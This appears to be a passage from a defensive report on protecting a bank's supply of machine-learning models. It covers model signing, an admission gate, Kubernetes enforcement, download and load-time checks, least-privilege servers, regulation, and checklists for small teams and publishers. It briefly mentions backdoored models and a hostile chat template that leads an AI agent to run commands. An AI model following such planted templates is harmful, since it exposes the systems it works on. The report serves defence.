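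Next, the bank signs the whole folder that its servers will load, including any wrapper scripts and settings its developers added. It can sign with a hardware key or with the identity of the automated job that admits the model. The servers then need to trust only the bank's identity, regardless of who published the model or whether they signed it.

This also avoids a problem with publishers' signatures. *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (Ayushi and Sharma, 2026), a conference talk by two Red Hat engineers, lists quantized models and models with merged adapters among the cases where verification still fails. An adapter is a small set of extra weights from further training, and merging it changes the original weights. The bank signs after making such changes, so its own signature matches.

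Signing takes seconds, but anyone who can use the bank's signing identity can approve any model. If the bank loses control of that identity, its servers must stop accepting it, and the bank must re-sign every model it has admitted.

### A gate that makes the decisions

Different teams in the bank may respond differently to the same missing signature or scanner alert. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a single gate that applies the same rules to every model before it enters a trusted system.

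The gate receives a model along with claims from its makers. Training claims cover the data, code, software versions and settings behind the model. Release claims include the model's format, whether it contains custom code, its scan results and the permissions it needs. The makers sign these claims and tie them to the model's checksum so nobody can attach them to a different file.

After checking the claims, rejecting unsafe formats and running scanners, the gate allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records its reasons. The gate doesn't require trustworthy claims, because many models come without them, but it quarantines a model if the evidence is insufficient. In an example from the paper, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and records what would fix the problem, such as a safer format or a signature. If the organisation also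 loads the model in a sandbox and sees it start an unexpected program or try to reach the network, the gate blocks it.

Tan and colleagues present this as a design and have not reported a trial. They plan to test it on the malicious models that the MalHug study collected, on models with backdoors and on a reconstruction of an attack on a PyTorch package. They plan to measure the share of attack steps at which at least one rule raises an alarm. They also plan to measure the false-alarm rate, without which that share will mean little, because a gate that stopped everything would score 100%.

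Most models could end up in quarantine while so few publishers sign anything. If staff have to review nearly all of them, they may soon start making routine exceptions. The bank can adopt the most useful part without building the gate, by recording what evidence was missing for each model and why someone accepted the model anyway.

### Enforcing the signature at deployment

The bank's signature protects it only if its servers refuse models without one. Many organisations run models on Kubernetes, an open-source system that manages programs across many servers and starts them in groups called pods. Sigstore offers an add-on for Kubernetes called the model validation operator. According to Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, it works like this:

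1. An administrator writes a policy with the location of the model, the location of its signature and the identity of the expected signer.
2. A developer puts a label on the pod that will run the model.
3. When someone creates the pod, the operator adds a small checking program that has to finish before anything else in the pod can start.
4. The checking program verifies the signature and the files.
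5. If the check succeeds, the model server starts. If it fails, the pod does not start.

The operator ignores pods without the label, and adding the label to an existing pod has no effect until Kubernetes recreates it. A developer who forgets the label gets an unchecked model, so the bank needs another rule to catch this. Ayushi and Sharma combine the operator with Kyverno, a tool that enforces rules on what may run in Kubernetes, to block programs that refer to unsigned models.

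The operator may not be ready for a bank's main systems. Sigstore introduced it as alpha software that allowed only one policy per namespace, a subdivision of a Kubernetes system. Red Hat sells a supported version, but *RHSA-2026:50911* (2026) still listed it as a "Technology Preview" on 5 August 2026, and Red Hat doesn't recommend such features for production, according to its *Release Notes*. *RHSA-2026:50904* (2026) announced the general release of Red Hat's command-line tool for signing and checking models on the same day. A cautious bank could call that tool from its own start-up script and try the operator on less important systems.

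If verification fails, the bank should keep the last verified version running, alert its security staff and compare the files with the signed manifest. People will be tempted to turn off the check to get the service back, so the bank should decide in advance who may do that.

### Models that arrive after the check

The operator checks files on storage that the pod can already reach, but many pods download their model as they start. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, July 2026) found that signature checks on the download path were still manual in KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes.

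Kubernetes applies its rules when someone creates a pod, which is too early to check some models. If the bank has packed its model into a container image, the pod's description can identify the image by checksum. A rule can require a signature on that image, and Kubernetes then fetches exactly that image. But if the model consists of loose files in cloud storage or on Hugging Face, the description contains only an address. After the rules have run, KServe's download program, the storage initializer, fetches whatever is at that address.

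Kliukovkin compared three ways to deliver a model and described a fourth, which KServe's developers were still reviewing:

| How the model arrives | Can a rule verify it before the pod starts? | 14 GB model, first start | 14 GB model, later start | 140 GB model, first start | 140 GB model, later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image attached to the pod as storage | Yes | 7.4 min | 11 s | 76 min | 12 s |
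| Image run as a companion container | Yes | 6.1 min | 15 s | 77 min | 16 s |
| Loose files from cloud storage | No | 2.3 min | 2.1 min | 39 min | 41 min |
| Image fetched by KServe's download program | No | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

A model packed as an image is slower to start the first time because Kubernetes writes the image to disk and then unpacks it. After that the server keeps a copy, so starting another instance takes seconds whatever the model's size, while loose files have to be transferred again at every start. For a model that the bank starts often on the same servers, an image is therefore faster as well as more secure.

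The tests ran on one machine with a fairly slow disk, using a tiny model padded with random data to reach each size. They measured delivery but not the time a large model takes to load onto a GPU. Kliukovkin wrote the code for the first method in the table, but published the test program and raw data so that others can repeat the comparison.

Packaging a model as a container image doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* describes settings that require an image to pass validation and to be identified by checksum rather than by a tag, which can be moved to a different image. Kliukovkin notes that such tools still need extra configuration to detect images attached as storage.

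### Verifying during the download

Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's download program check loose files, because it is the only part of the platform that handles every byte. The bank could give the program an expected checksum, an expected signer or both. The checksum would cover the manifest of the model's folder. The signature would be in the OMS format, so publishers and companies could use the signatures they already make.

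The proposal also includes checking the model's name and, where possible, its version, because an older release or a different model from the same signer would have a valid signature too.

The bank could choose between two modes. In "enforce" mode, the pod doesn't start if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking program. An attacker who controls the storage could use this to keep the bank's models from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the better of two bad outcomes. In "warn" mode, the pod starts anyway and reports the problem. This doesn't protect against an attacker, but it lets the bank find out which of its models would fail before it switches to "enforce" mode.

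Kliukovkin also measured how much time the checksums would add. Downloading 140 gigabytes took 2,220 seconds. Hashing the data as it arrived made no measurable difference, because the processor could hash much faster than the disk and network could deliver. Hashing the files afterwards took another 1,186 seconds, adding 53%, because the machine had to read everything from disk again. For the 14-gigabyte model, hashing afterwards added 7%. A faster disk would shorten this second read but not remove it. Kliukovkin didn't measure the signature check, which should take about the same time for a model of any size.

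KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal at the time of the study, so the bank can't yet rely on it. Until they adopt something similar, the bank can package its signed models as images or write a start-up script that hashes the files as they download.

### Checking again when the model loads

Someone with access to the server could change the model after the deployment check, and Kubernetes doesn't rerun that check if the model server crashes and restarts within the same pod. The bank can reduce the risk by giving the model server read-only access to the folder and hashing each file in memory just before loading it.

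*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a tool that records a model's checksum and the versions of selected software packages when someone saves the model. Before a program opens the model, the tool checks whether either has changed. Checking the versions helps because an unchanged file can behave differently when the software around it changes. For example, a pickle file that is fairly safe to open in a current version of PyTorch would run without restrictions on a server that still uses PyTorch 2.5 with its default settings.

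In Dhekne's tests, checking a 1-gibibyte model took 3.3 seconds. At that speed, the 16-gigabyte example would take about 50 seconds. The record is an ordinary file beside the model and doesn't prove who made it, so the bank should create it first and then sign it along with the model. If a check fails during loading, the server should refuse to load the model. Staff can restore the signed copy from the internal store, but they should keep the altered files for investigators.

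### Running the model with few permissions

A model server needs to read the model's files, use the GPU, receive requests and return answers. It rarely needs to contact the internet, change its own files or hold the keys to the bank's cloud account. Tan and colleagues recommend limits of this kind and central logs, which let investigators reconstruct what happened.

These limits would have reduced the harm from most of the attacks found on Hugging Face. A reverse shell has to connect to the attacker's computer, and the stealer in the AI agent's campaign had to upload what it found. On a server without outgoing connections or valuable credentials, neither would have achieved much. The limits take some work to set up, because libraries often try to contact the hub at start-up and developers have to configure them to work offline. Blocked connections also give a useful warning, so the bank should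 disconnect and investigate any server that tries to contact the outside world when it never should.

The bank also has to restrict the AI agent's tools, because network limits on the model server don't help if a hostile chat template makes the agent run a command on another machine. NCSC-NZ also recommends monitoring inputs and outputs, which might reveal a backdoor when it first takes effect, but by then someone has already received the harmful answer.

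### Binding law and official advice

Binding law is less detailed than the bank's nine steps. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have suitable protection against, among other things, tampering with training data and pre-trained components. A system that scores loan applicants would normally count as high-risk, so the article could apply to the bank, but it doesn't prescribe checksums, signatures or scanners. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must take care with components from others and draw up a software bill of materials, and most of their duties begin in December 2027. The act probably applies to the maker of a device that contains the model, but not to a bank that only runs the model on its own servers.

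ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) is a European standard for the security of AI models and systems. ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, adopted it on 8 December 2025. Its 13 principles include tracking assets, securing the supply chain and documenting models, which correspond to the bank's inventory, admission checks and records. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the British government's code of practice and on earlier guidelines from British and American agencies.

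European standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The bank could require its suppliers to follow this one. AI News (2026) describes it as a benchmark for companies to use alongside the AI Act. The standard does not apply to academics who build systems purely for research.

The agencies' guidance is advice. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint recommendations on running AI systems that somebody else developed. NCSC-NZ's 2026 guidance is more specific about model files. It advises organisations to:

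- require and maintain bills of materials for AI and other software
- check models with checksums, hashes or digital signatures
- keep a registry of versions that they have verified, tested and approved
- consider model scanners
- give software only the permissions it needs

The guidance links the risks it covers to a NIST classification of attacks on machine learning. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the guidance lists as further reading, is also voluntary.

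### A short version for a small team

A team with one server and no security staff would gain little from its own signing system. It can get much of the protection in an afternoon:

1. Find the model through a link on the publisher's own website, not through a search on the hub.
2. Download safetensors files by commit identifier, keep a copy and store the checksums somewhere else.
3. Leave trust_remote_code off and read the chat template.
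4. Use current versions of PyTorch and llama.cpp.
5. Run the model in a container without internet access, passwords or access keys.

If the team must use a stranger's GGUF file, it should at least compare the chat template with the original publisher's and check that the file ends where the last tensor ends. If a model works only with custom code, the team should choose another model unless somebody can read the Python file. The container matters most for a team that can't review much, because it limits the harm from whatever the team overlooks.

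### A short version for a model publisher

A publisher can spare every user some of this work:

1. Release weights only in data-only formats and leave out pickle files that the model doesn't need, such as saved training settings.
2. Sign the whole folder from an automated release job, before uploading it.
3. State the expected signer on the publisher's own website, and announce that every release will have a signature, so that users notice a missing one.
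4. Publish the popular quantized versions too, with signatures and the full recipe, so that users don't depend on strangers' copies.
5. Complete the model card with the datasets, licence and limitations, which are frequently missing from AIBOMs.
6. Watch the transparency log for signatures that the publisher didn't make.
7. Keep control of old account names after a merger or a change of brand.
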